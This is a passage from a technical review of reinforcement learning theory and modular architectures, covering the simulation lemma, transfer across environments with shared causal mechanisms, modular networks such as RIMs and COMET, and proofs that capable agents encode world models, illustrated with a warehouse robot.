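When the dynamics do change, the agent has to plan with a repaired model, and repairs are rarely exact. The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in a model can differ from its value in the real environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and its next-state probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon_T$, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the original lemma is

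$$\bigl|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\bigr| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr replace the right-hand side with the smallest limit that is always valid:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

For example, if the rewards are exact and the model assigns 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong next states at each step, then $\epsilon_T = 0.02$.

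| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The original limit is too high because it adds another 1 per cent at every step, which would eventually put more than 100 per cent of the probability in the wrong place. The tight limit describes a case that can occur. Suppose the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the model has a 1 per cent chance per step of entering a state with no further reward. After 100 steps, the chance of still receiving rewards in the model is only 37 per cent.

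An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice the limit, because it may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is about 1.7 out of a possible return of 10, and with 0.99 it is nearly the whole return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also stresses that reward errors are less severe than transition errors, which the original lemma multiplies by the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

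If three of the robot's four mechanisms are exactly right and the fourth misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, the whole transition misplaces at most 1 per cent. An agent that repairs the one wrong mechanism well therefore has a good model overall, and the lemma turns this into a guarantee about the policy. But the factorisation does not lessen the effect of the horizon. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), approximate factorisation reduces the data requirement without changing how it depends on the discount factor and the accuracy.

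The lemma is also of little use in the example of the two routes. Suppose the drain has risen by a factor of 1.3 and the robot estimates 1.2. It expects the short route to take 4.8 units, but the route takes 5.2, so the robot gets stranded and scores 22 points less than it would have on the long route. If the true factor is 2, however, any estimate between 1.25 and 2.5 leads to the right choice. The harm from an error depends on whether it crosses a threshold. The lemma doesn't account for this because it measures how much probability is misplaced, regardless of how far it is from the true value. If a model assigns all its probability to 4.8 when the true value is 5.2, all of that probability counts as misplaced, even though the prediction is close.

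A cautious agent could plan for a range of models instead. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) estimates the mechanisms separately and plans for the worst case. After any amount of experience, the method gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in the true environment, and this bound holds with high probability. If experience had only narrowed the drain factor to between 1.1 and 1.4, the robot would take the long route, which is worth 2 throughout that range. It would earn 3 points less than it could have if the true factor was 1.1, but it would never get stranded.

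The 2022 survey describes a second version of the lemma for a model whose error is measured on data from an earlier policy. This version adds a term for the difference between the earlier and new policies, so the guarantee is weaker if a repair sends the robot down a route it has rarely taken.

### Similar environments and a hidden policy

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, show that environments with nearly the same rewards and transitions can be very hard to handle together, although the simulation lemma suggests this should be easy. In their main setting, an agent can sample environments from a distribution and must find a single policy that does well on average across them.

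The Weak Proximity condition requires the environments to have the same states and actions, rewards that differ by at most $\xi_r$, and transition probabilities that differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$. It also requires a single policy to be optimal, or nearly so, from the starting state in every environment.

If an episode lasts $H$ steps and its total reward never exceeds 1, a policy's values in two such environments differ by at most $(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})H$. For example, if an episode has 100 steps, the transitions are identical, and the rewards differ by at most 0.0001, the values differ by at most 0.01, so a good policy for one environment is good for all of them. If the rewards can differ by up to 0.01, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible values.

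Malik and colleagues prove that when rewards differ by an amount of order $1/H$, finding a policy within 1/4 of the best can take a number of queries exponential in either $H$ or the number of features that describe a state and action. This holds even if the environments share the same deterministic transitions, a simulator lets the agent try any action in any state, and each environment is easy to solve separately.

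The proof uses a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. A small version has four main branches with four leaves each, and four environments that differ in which leaves pay:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
| Branch B | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |
| Branch C | Leaf 3 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 3 |
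| Branch D | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 |

In any one environment, the agent can pick a branch at random and search its leaves until it finds a reward. But a path to leaf 1 of branch A leads to a reward in only one environment out of four, while the path to leaf 3 of branch C leads to one in every environment. To find that path, the agent has to find the branch that differs from the others.

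With four branches, the unusual one is easy to find. In the full construction, the tree has $H$ levels and $2^{H/2-1}$ branches halfway down, or about 560 trillion if $H$ is 100. All but one follow the same pattern, so searching an ordinary branch reveals almost nothing about where the unusual one is. The reward of 1 is spread over the lower part of the path in amounts of order $1/H$, which is why the environments look so similar step by step.

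Malik and colleagues extend the result to agents that are allowed to adapt. If an agent is to solve a new environment from the same distribution in substantially fewer queries than it would need without training, it may need exponentially many queries during training. They also construct a version in which the environments have identical rewards and slightly different transitions. Every path leads towards the same reward, but on most paths the agent drops out with probability $10/H$ at each of the last $H/2$ steps. With $H = 100$, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out at each of 50 steps, so on those paths it reaches the reward in only about one attempt in 200.

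### What a shared policy from every state adds

Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, including those it would never visit from the start state. The tree violates this condition because, once the agent is in branch A, the best leaf depends on the environment.

If the environments also share deterministic transitions, an agent can find a good policy one step at a time. At each step, it samples environments, estimates the best value obtainable after each action, averages these estimates across environments and takes the action with the highest average. Malik and colleagues assume that the agent can estimate these values efficiently.

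In the tree, this procedure fails at the first step. In each environment, every main branch contains some path worth 1, so all the averages are equal, and the agent finds out too late that no single path through its chosen branch is good across environments. Under Strong Proximity, a state with a high average value also has a single policy that achieves nearly all of that value. With 100 steps, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about nine million sampled environments per step, which is a large number but far smaller than the 560 trillion branches.

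The guarantee holds however much the rewards differ, as long as the shared policy remains nearly optimal. But it is sensitive to small imperfections. If the shared policy is up to 0.001 short of optimal in each environment, the possible loss over 100 steps grows by 0.3. Malik and colleagues call their setting a toy one and suggest that the exact condition for efficient generalisation lies between Weak and Strong Proximity.

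The negative theorem does not refute the argument for partial relearning, even though the tree's environments share all their transition mechanisms and differ only in the reward function, which is as sparse as a shift can be by a count of mechanisms. The theorem's main task is to find one policy for all environments, while a robot with a worn battery only has to do well with the battery it has. Each of the tree's environments is easy to solve on its own.

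The version with adaptation is harder to dismiss, but its relevance depends on what kind of mechanism changes. The tree could be described as a factored MDP with one variable for each past choice. Those variables have trivial rules, since each keeps its value once the agent has chosen. The reward, however, depends on nearly all of them, so its table has exponentially many rows. Rosenberg and Mansour's result that regret must grow exponentially with the number of parents already implies that such a mechanism can be very hard to learn. A drain rule with two or three parents has a far smaller table. The theorem does show that changing only one mechanism guarantees little about transfer unless that mechanism is small.

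### Planning for environments never seen

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*, prove a positive result about systematic generalisation across environments that share mechanisms. They consider a "universe" of possibly infinitely many environments with the same states and actions. The agent can collect data from only a few of them, without rewards. It generalises systematically if, given any environment in the universe and any reward function, it can produce a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best one without further data.

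They write each environment's transition rule as a shared causal model multiplied by factors specific to that environment, and make four assumptions:

- **Sparseness:** in the shared causal graph, each variable has at most $Z$ parents.
- **λ-sufficiency:** for every state and action, the shared model's probabilities differ from the environment's true ones by at most $\lambda$, adding up the absolute differences.
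- **Diversity:** the only arrows common to all the training environments are those common to the whole universe.
- **Evenness:** the factors specific to each environment average out over the training environments.

The training warehouses would violate diversity if, for example, every one had a ramp beside its charger, because the robot might mistake a causal arrow that holds only in those warehouses for a universal one. They would violate evenness if most had worn batteries, because the average battery drain would be too high.

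In each training environment, the learning algorithm samples states and actions evenly and tests which current variables each variable at the next step depends on. It keeps the dependencies that appear in all environments, then estimates each mechanism by counting outcomes in the pooled data. It doesn't need special interventions to find the direction of the dependencies, because causes come before effects.

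A planning oracle then turns the model and the given reward into a policy. The theorem assumes that this procedure exists and does not count its computing time. This is a substantial assumption because planning in a factored MDP can take exponentially long.

With $M$ training environments, $d_S$ state variables of $n$ values each, and $H$ steps, the number of samples needed is of order

$$\frac{M H^6 d_S^3 Z^2 n^{5Z+3}}{\epsilon^2},$$

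ignoring logarithmic factors. The policy then falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon + \epsilon_\lambda$ with high probability, where

$$\epsilon_\lambda = 2\lambda H^3 d_S n^{2Z+1}.$$

The theorem also requires the new environment's own transition rule to factor, with at most $2Z$ parents per variable.

The bound is polynomial in the number of variables and steps, but it is far too large to use for deciding how much data to collect. For three training warehouses, ten steps, four variables of ten values with two parents each, and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about $10^{24}$ samples. Each additional parent multiplies this by more than 100,000. Mutti and colleagues acknowledge that learning each environment separately has a better bound when there are few environments. The shared model has the advantage when the universe is very large and a few environments are enough to learn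 what they all have in common.

More data reduces $\epsilon$ but not $\epsilon_\lambda$. For the same robot, $\epsilon_\lambda$ is 800 million times $\lambda$, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10. This formula is very loose. If the agent knew the shared model exactly, applying the simulation lemma directly would limit the loss to 100 times $\lambda$, which is 1 point out of 10 when $\lambda$ is 0.01.

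Some of the loss is unavoidable, however, as the two routes show. Suppose half of the training warehouses have sound batteries and half have batteries that drain twice as fast. The shared model gives each drain rate a probability of one half. In that model, the short route is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5 and the long one is worth 2, so the robot plans to take the long route everywhere. It does as well as possible with a worn battery but scores 3 points less than it could with a sound one. The robot could not learn which battery the next warehouse has from any amount of data from the training warehouses. Mutti and colleagues say that only interaction with the new environment can overcome this error.

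One test of the method used a small simulation in which each environment was a person. The actions were amounts of exercise, sleep, study, vegetables and caffeine, and the outcomes were weight and academic performance. Some effects were common to everyone, such as the effect of study on performance, while others occurred only in some people, such as the effect of caffeine on weight. With enough data from three simulated people, the algorithm recovered the shared graph exactly. The error of the shared transition model levelled off at about 0.05, because the three people did not fully satisfy evenness. The estimated value function for a new person came close to the best one.

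The theorem shows that shared mechanisms can support good policies in unseen environments if they explain nearly all of the dynamics. It applies poorly to a worn battery, because the shared model leaves out the difference in drain.

### How much new data a shift requires

In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied whether an agent that can collect data after a shift can do better than learning from scratch. They considered MDPs without a factored structure. The agent has a large dataset from an old environment and can act in a new one with different transition probabilities.

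Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, the agent needs on the order of $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ new samples, the same order as an agent with no old data, even if the two environments are very similar. This happens when the environments differ enough to affect the choice of policy but too little for the difference to be detected without a great deal of data.

The second theorem excludes these cases. It assumes that the transition probabilities for each combination of state and action are either unchanged or different by at least a known amount $\beta$. The agent first explores enough to find the set $\mathcal{B}$ of changed combinations. It then uses the old data for everything else and collects new data only for $\mathcal{B}$. The number of new samples is of order

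$$\min\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2},\; \frac{H^3|\mathcal{B}|}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^2S^2A}{(\sigma\beta)^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily the agent can reach every state and action. The last term is the cost of finding what changed. It does not depend on $\epsilon$, so if the agent needs a very accurate policy, the size of $\mathcal{B}$ dominates.

In a test on a 16-cell grid with four actions, the new environment had three cells that the agent could not leave. The algorithm found the best policy after about a million steps, sooner than a leading method that ignored the old data. It still outperformed that method when given the wrong value of $\beta$.

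This is close to a proof of partial relearning, including the work of locating the change, but it counts rows of an undivided table instead of mechanisms. For the robot with four ten-valued variables and five actions, that table has 50,000 rows. Every row includes a prediction of the next charge, so if four of the five actions use charge, a worn battery changes 40,000 rows. The theorem then guarantees a saving of at most a fifth. With four mechanisms of 500 rows each, the same wear changes 400 of 2,000 rows, and an equivalent theorem for factored MDPs could guarantee a saving of up to four fifths.

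*Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) models the shift between tasks as a sparse difference added to a simple (low-rank) structure that all tasks share. Its algorithm uses the earlier task to narrow down the possible differences, and its regret bound shows how much the similarity between tasks helps. But the model adds its components together, whereas a causal factorization multiplies its mechanisms, so a change to one mechanism may alter many of the components. The bound therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that a robot with a worn battery has little to relearn.

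## Modular networks compared with single networks trained on varied environments

The guarantees for partial relearning assume a model already divided into mechanisms, but a neural network is divided this way only if its design or training makes it so. One option is to build the network from modules, each with its own parameters, and get each module to learn a different mechanism. The alternative is to train a single large network in many different environments and let training determine its internal organisation.

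### Experts that compete for data

*Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* describes how to make modules specialise by having them compete for data. The researchers altered images of handwritten digits in ten ways: four-pixel shifts in eight directions, contrast inversion and added noise. They trained ten small networks, called experts, to undo these changes. The training data included a separate set of unaltered digits, but no labels identifying the change made to each altered image.

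For each altered image, the algorithm

1. has every expert produce a corrected version,
2. scores these versions with another network, which learns to tell real digits from the experts' output, and
3. trains only the expert with the highest score.

An expert that happens to be slightly better at removing noise wins more of the noisy images, and training on them makes it better still. This training doesn't help it undo shifts, because the two mechanisms share no information, so other experts can win the shifted images.

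In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one change. In the other three, one expert learned to undo two changes and another learned none. A classifier trained on ordinary digits recognised 40 per cent of the altered digits, but almost 99 per cent after the experts had corrected them. The experts could also correct letters from other alphabets. A single network with about twice as many parameters as all ten experts together learned only to restore the contrast.

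However, the researchers first had to train each expert to reproduce its input before the competition began. Without this step, one expert could win many kinds of image early on, and the others struggled to catch up. Only one of ten such runs went reasonably well. *Modular Networks* (2018) discusses the same problem, which it calls "module collapse". Favoured modules train faster, so their lead grows. The feedback that creates specialists can therefore also leave only a few modules in use.

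### Modules that exchange information

Each digit expert works alone on a whole image. In most environments, several mechanisms operate at once and affect one another, so the modules that model them have to exchange information. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) designed a network for this in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. The network's modules, called RIMs, each have their own memory and update rule.

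The modules compete and communicate through attention, a technique in which a network compares a query with a set of items and reads most from the ones that match best. At each step, every module computes a query from its memory and compares it with the input and with an empty item. The modules that give the least attention to the empty item win and update their memories from the input, while the others keep theirs unchanged. Each winner then reads from the memories of all the modules, including those that lost. In the warehouse, a module for the load could stay inactive while the robot drives down the aisle, and an active module for the battery could still read from the load module's memory that a crate is aboard.

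In one test, a network had to remember a short sequence through a long pause and then repeat it. After training with pauses of 50 steps, RIMs still had an error of 0.00 with pauses of 200 steps, compared with 0.54 for a transformer and 3.56 for an LSTM, a standard network with a single memory. In another test, networks read images of digits one pixel at a time. They trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones:

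| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

With four active modules, RIMs did much better than the LSTM at 19 × 19 pixels, but with five they did worse. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the number of active modules, which someone has to choose. Goyal and colleagues also replaced the LSTM in a reinforcement learning agent with RIMs, which greatly improved the agent's performance across the Atari games. In a task where the agent had to fetch an object among distracting objects it had not seen before, RIMs did much better than an LSTM.

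Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, gave the parts of this network different learning speeds. The active modules learn quickly from short stretches of experience, while the attention that selects and connects them learns slowly from stretches four times as long. This suits a world in which individual rules change often but the way they fit together is stable. For example, a worn battery changes the drain rule but not the causal graph.

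Their main transfer test, however, did not change any rules. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, first in small rooms and then, without further training, in larger ones:

| Network | Success in harder rooms | Success in the hardest rooms |
|---|---|---|
| RIMs with fast and slow learning | 100% | 47% |
| LSTM | 100% | 19% |
| RIMs with one learning speed | 89% | 2% |

The RIMs whose modules learned quickly and whose attention learned slowly did best. Ordinary RIMs did worse than the LSTM, so modules alone did not help here. In a separate comparison, two learning speeds also improved an LSTM, which suggests that part of the gain does not come from modularity. Reversing the speeds in the RIMs gave poor results.

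### Keeping the modules and relearning when to use them

Lei, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Compete and Compose*, took the opposite approach with a world model called COMET. In a new environment, COMET keeps its modules fixed and relearns only when to use each one. Their traffic example shows why this might work. Cars in different places may follow different rules, but stopping at a red light looks much the same everywhere. If blue cars in a new town ignore red lights, the model can already predict how a car stops and how it drives on, so it only has to learn which of these a blue car will do.

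COMET first learns its modules by competition. Each module predicts how one object will change, given the state of one other object. With four modules and five candidate objects, the model makes 20 predictions for each object and trains only the module that made the most accurate one. To prevent collapse, it trains all the modules equally at first and then picks winners over several consecutive steps. In a new environment, the model finds the module and the second object that best explain each recorded movement, then trains a classifier to make the same choice from the current state.

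COMET's modules matched the true types of interaction well. Its closest competitor, a descendant of RIMs that selects modules by attention, learned modules that did not clearly match those types. After a small amount of new data, COMET predicted a new environment more accurately than the other models, both for particles that attracted or repelled one another and for simulated traffic. With enough data, all the models did about equally well, as in the two-variable experiments of Bengio and colleagues. In a simulated hockey game, a single network that processed all the players at once did better, because a player's next move often depends on more than one other player.

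COMET was given the outlines of the objects in its images, and its experiments involved no actions or rewards. It also cannot change or add modules in a new environment. For example, a robot that had worked with both good and worn batteries could have a module for each and quickly learn which one applied, but it could not adapt to a battery that drained in an unfamiliar way.

### Feedback for one decision at a time

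Separate modules are of little use if every mistake changes all of them. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a kitchen where one cook heats tortillas, another adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change only what the second cook does. In reinforcement learning, credit assignment turns rewards into corrections for individual decisions.

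Many popular algorithms, known as policy-gradient methods, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, a correction to one action affects the others. Suppose that each action $k$ has a score $b_k$ and a probability

$$\pi(k) = \frac{e^{b_k}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}}.$$

If the robot takes the short route with probability 0.7, the long route with probability 0.2 and waits with probability 0.1, an update that discourages the short route lowers that route's score in proportion to 0.3. It also raises the scores for the long route and waiting in proportion to 0.2 and 0.1. Q-learning with a table would change only the entry for the action the robot took.

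Chang and colleagues call credit assignment modular if the correction to one decision contains no information about the correction to another, given what happened and the current decision rules. They prove that no policy-gradient method meets this condition, nor does any method that adds up rewards over several steps before each correction. Methods that look one step ahead, such as Q-learning, do meet it, provided that no two states in a run lead to the same next state. For the decisions to stay independent during learning, they must also share no parameters, which rules out the usual deep versions of Q-learning.

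One algorithm that qualifies holds an auction at every step. Each action has its own network, which bids for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and receives the reward plus the highest bid at the next step. Chang and colleagues compared this algorithm with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, on nine small transfer tasks. In each task, an agent that had learned a sequence of two or three correct decisions had to change one of them.

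The auction algorithm adapted fastest in all nine tasks, and in one it was 13.9 times as efficient as PPO. In that task only the last of three decisions had to change, but the policy-gradient methods seemed to unlearn the first two and then relearn them. PPO with a separate network for each action did better than ordinary PPO but worse than the auction algorithm, so separate networks do not explain the whole advantage. Separate networks mattered more in another experiment, where agents returned to an old task after learning a new one. PPO with separate networks relearned the old task about as efficiently as the auction algorithm, while ordinary PPO needed more than ten times as much experience.

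These modules correspond to the agent's decisions, while partial relearning concerns the environment's mechanisms. Also, in these tasks, only one decision ever has to change. In the example with two routes, a worn battery changed both which route the robot chose and whether it accepted the job. Modular credit assignment may save much less training after a shift like that, even though only one mechanism has changed.

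### Whether modules specialise without pressure

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, asked whether modules divide up the work when nothing except the task encourages them to. They trained about 20,000 networks on artificial problems with known rules. In the simplest, the input was two numbers and a label, and the label determined which weighted sum of the numbers was correct. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had as many modules as there were rules. The researchers compared four designs:

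- a single network,
- a modular network that learned from the whole input which modules to use,
- a modular network that chose its modules from the rule label alone, and
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

One of their measures of collapse is

$$1 - R \min_m p(m),$$

where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is the share of the work that module $m$ does. The measure is 0 if all modules do equal shares and 1 if some module is never active. If four modules do 40, 30, 25 and 5 per cent of the work, it is 0.8.

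The networks with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, on both familiar and shifted data, and their lead was greatest when there were many rules. A suitable division of rules among modules therefore helps, but the networks didn't learn one through ordinary training. Some of their modules did little or nothing, others covered several rules, and both problems became worse as the number of rules grew. Even choosing modules from the rule label alone helped only partly. Ordinary modular networks generally beat single networks by a small margin, though single networks sometimes did better when there were few rules.

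Mittal and colleagues gave every network unlimited fresh data, so they did not measure whether modular networks need less data. They tested transfer to larger inputs and longer sequences, but kept the rules the same. The results are still strong evidence that modules need some pressure to specialise, such as the competition in COMET.

### Which representations help an agent generalise

Modular designs also assume that an agent will benefit from having separate variables. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, tested this with a robotic finger that had to touch a cube or push it to a target. They trained 240 encoders, networks that compress a camera image into ten numbers, then kept the encoders fixed and trained 11,520 policies on top of them. They trained the policies on cubes of four colours and tested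 them with other colours, a sphere and a real robot.

Some encoders were well disentangled, meaning that each number in their output tracked one factor, such as the cube's colour or the angle of a joint. In the cube-touching task, disentanglement was weakly related to performance on colours that were new to the policy but familiar to the encoder. This relation disappeared among encoders whose output captured the factors equally accurately. Disentanglement was unrelated to performance on colours that were new to both the policy and the encoder.

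A test that took little computing predicted performance much better. The researchers trained a small network to read factors such as the cube's position from the encoder's output, then measured its accuracy on images with the same kind of shift that the policy would face. For the touching task, the test took about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a policy. They used it to pick 50 policies trained only in simulation, which they ran on the real robot with green and blue cubes. About 80 per cent of these policies brought the finger to within 5 centimetres of the cube.

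The study is good evidence against assuming that separate variables lead to robust behaviour. It is weaker evidence about partial relearning, because touching an object is largely the same task when its colour and shape change, and no policy had to adapt. The policies were also ordinary networks with no built-in way to use separate variables. A penalty that encourages a policy to rely on fewer inputs improved generalisation, but disentangled encoders still had no clear advantage.

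### One network and many environments

If modules rarely specialise unaided and disentangled variables don't reliably help, the division may be unnecessary. The rival view is that one large network trained in enough varied environments will also work in new ones. Designers could train the warehouse robot in thousands of simulated warehouses with different battery drain rates. A network with a memory could learn to estimate the drain rate from its first few commands and plan its charging accordingly, without changing its parameters. It would then adapt to a worn battery even if no part of the network corresponded to the battery.

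Some of the earlier evidence supports this view. Huang and colleagues' AdaRL kept most of its advantage over a fixed policy without its causal graph. Träuble and colleagues found that encoders trained on noisy images transferred better to new colours and to the real robot, which suggests that even crude variation in training can help.

Large world models have also become much more capable without a module for each mechanism. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft by practising inside a world model learned only from recordings of the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The result shows how much a single large model can learn about one complex world, but the rules of Minecraft were the same in the recordings and in the test, so it does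 not show how quickly the model could be corrected if a rule changed.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that accurate prediction does not reliably lead a network to learn mechanisms. They cite models that predicted the orbits of planets accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics, and evidence that large models of gene activity do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting how a cell responds to a disturbance. The second example is closer to partial relearning, because a disturbance is an intervention. Both examples are reasons not to infer a network's internal organisation from its accuracy, though they do not show that more varied training would fail.

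In reply to the rival view, Schölkopf and colleagues argue that nobody can verify in advance whether the training environments are diverse enough. The robot's designers might vary the battery's drain rate, the floor and the weight of the crates, but never think of a wheel that slips only when the battery is low. The robot could pass every test they devised and still fail when the wheel slipped.

The reply is right, but it also applies to modular networks. COMET has no module for an interaction missing from its training data, and competing experts can separate only the changes that occur in the images.

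Modules can reduce the number of environments an agent needs to train in. If each of the robot's four mechanisms has ten versions, there are 10,000 possible kinds of warehouse. Ten well-chosen warehouses can include every version once, and a correctly divided model could then predict all 10,000. A single network might also generalise to the other 9,990, but nothing in its structure guarantees that it will. For example, the ordinary network in Pitis and colleagues' experiment with the L-shaped path generalised poorly to new combinations.

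### What robust decisions reveal about causes

If varied training does produce a robust agent, the agent may have learned a causal model anyway. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result of this kind. They assume that

- the agent makes a single decision, which does not change any of the environmental variables that affect its reward,
- the best decision depends on how those variables are distributed,
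- the reward function is known, and
- the agent has an optimal policy for every local intervention, such as fixing a variable at one value, and for every random mixture of such interventions.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the reward.

The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether the robot's battery drain will be high or low. With a crate aboard, drain is high with probability 0.8. An experimenter puts a crate aboard and, with probability $q$, also forces the drain to be low. The agent knows $q$ but not the outcome. The probability of high drain is then $0.8(1-q)$, so an optimal agent predicts "high" until $q$ reaches 0.375, where that probability falls to one half. An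 observer who sees the agent switch at 0.375 can calculate the original probability of high drain as $0.5 / (1 - 0.375) = 0.8$.

If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, an observer can still recover an approximate model, although weak causal links may be missing from it. For small losses, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the loss. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to find good policies after such interventions.

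The first assumption excludes most of reinforcement learning. It holds when the agent only predicts the drain, but not when it drives to the bench, because driving affects the drain. Richens and Everitt state that their theorems do not cover Markov decision processes in which actions affect the reward through the state. The theorem also takes the policies as given, so an agent that relearned everything from scratch after each intervention would satisfy the assumptions just as well as one that relearned a single mechanism.

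### What general agents know about transitions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents whose actions do affect the state. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent must see the full state and be able to reach any state from any other. It receives goals of up to $n$ steps, such as "load a crate, then reach the bench, then return", and for every such goal its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

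The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again depends on finding where the agent's choice switches, this time between two incompatible goals. Roughly, an observer could ask the robot to make either at most $k$ or more than $k$ of its next 100 forward commands succeed, and to signal its choice with its first action. If each command succeeds with probability 0.9, a capable robot switches its choice when $k$ is about 90.

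With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound gives these errors:

| Longest goals, in steps | Error for a transition with probability 0.9 | Error for a transition with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.014 | 0.005 |

An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have more accurate knowledge of its environment. The behavior of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step gives no information about the transition probabilities. But even at 101 steps, the possible error in the probability of the rare transition is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat that transition as impossible. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption about success rates.

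Real agents are usually better at some tasks than at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore gives guarantees for one transition at a time. It uses goals whose best chance of success depends on only one transition probability, so good performance on those goals limits the agent's error for that transition. An agent might model the robot's movement accurately but its battery drain poorly.

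### Why a recoverable model may not be divided

These theorems concern what information an agent has, but partial relearning depends on how the agent stores it. Richens and colleagues' algorithm uses only the agent's policy. If two agents always behave in the same way, the algorithm recovers the same model from both, even if one has a separate module for every mechanism and the other has none. The recovered model is also a single table of transitions, not divided by mechanism. Richens and Everitt recover separate mechanisms, but the experimenter supplies the variables and intervenes on them, so the result doesn't show that the agent represents those variables separately. The 2025 theorem also assumes that transition probabilities never change, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose battery has just worn out.

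For example, suppose the warehouse robot travels to any of the ten cells beyond the charger and back. With a sound battery, a round trip uses three percentage points of charge per cell of distance. One version of the robot stores this rate and multiplies it by the distance. Another stores a list of the minimum charge for each trip: 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30. Both versions always make the same decisions, and an observer could work out the drain rate from either. When the battery wears out and the rate doubles, the first version must correct one number, while the second must correct ten.

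## What it means to generalise, and which tasks would test it

The two robots that store the drain rate differently score the same in any test with a sound battery. They also score the same on their first trip with a worn battery, because neither has learned about the wear yet. Only a test that measures how much they have to learn afterwards can distinguish them. Whether separate mechanisms help an agent generalise therefore depends on what "generalise" means, which Schölkopf and colleagues left open. They note that researchers use the word both for going from one data point to the next within a distribution and for the much harder task of going from one problem to the next.

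*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of the easier kind. It uses recorded trajectories to set a lower limit that holds with high probability on the average return of a set of policies. Because successive steps of a trajectory are not independent, the limit depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting later ones. For the warehouse robot, the guarantee could cover future trips with the same battery but not with a worn one, because the theorem assumes that the MDP stays the same.

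### Contexts and zero-shot transfer

The usual formal setting for the harder kind is the contextual MDP, a family of MDPs indexed by a context that stays fixed within an episode. In Kirk and colleagues' version, the full state is a pair $(s', c)$, and the context $c$ can affect the transitions, the reward, the starting state and the observations. For the robot, $c$ could be a multiplier on battery drain, with 1 for a sound battery and 2 for a worn one. In medicine, each patient could be a context, because patients react differently to the same treatment. A battery that fails halfway through a trip doesn't fit the definition, because the context would change within an episode.

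A zero-shot policy transfer problem consists of a contextual MDP, a set of training contexts, a set of test contexts and a limit on training. The aim is to maximise expected return in the test contexts without further training. The policy may have memory, so it can still adapt to what it observes during an episode.

Researchers often report the generalisation gap as well, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in training and in the test:

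$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

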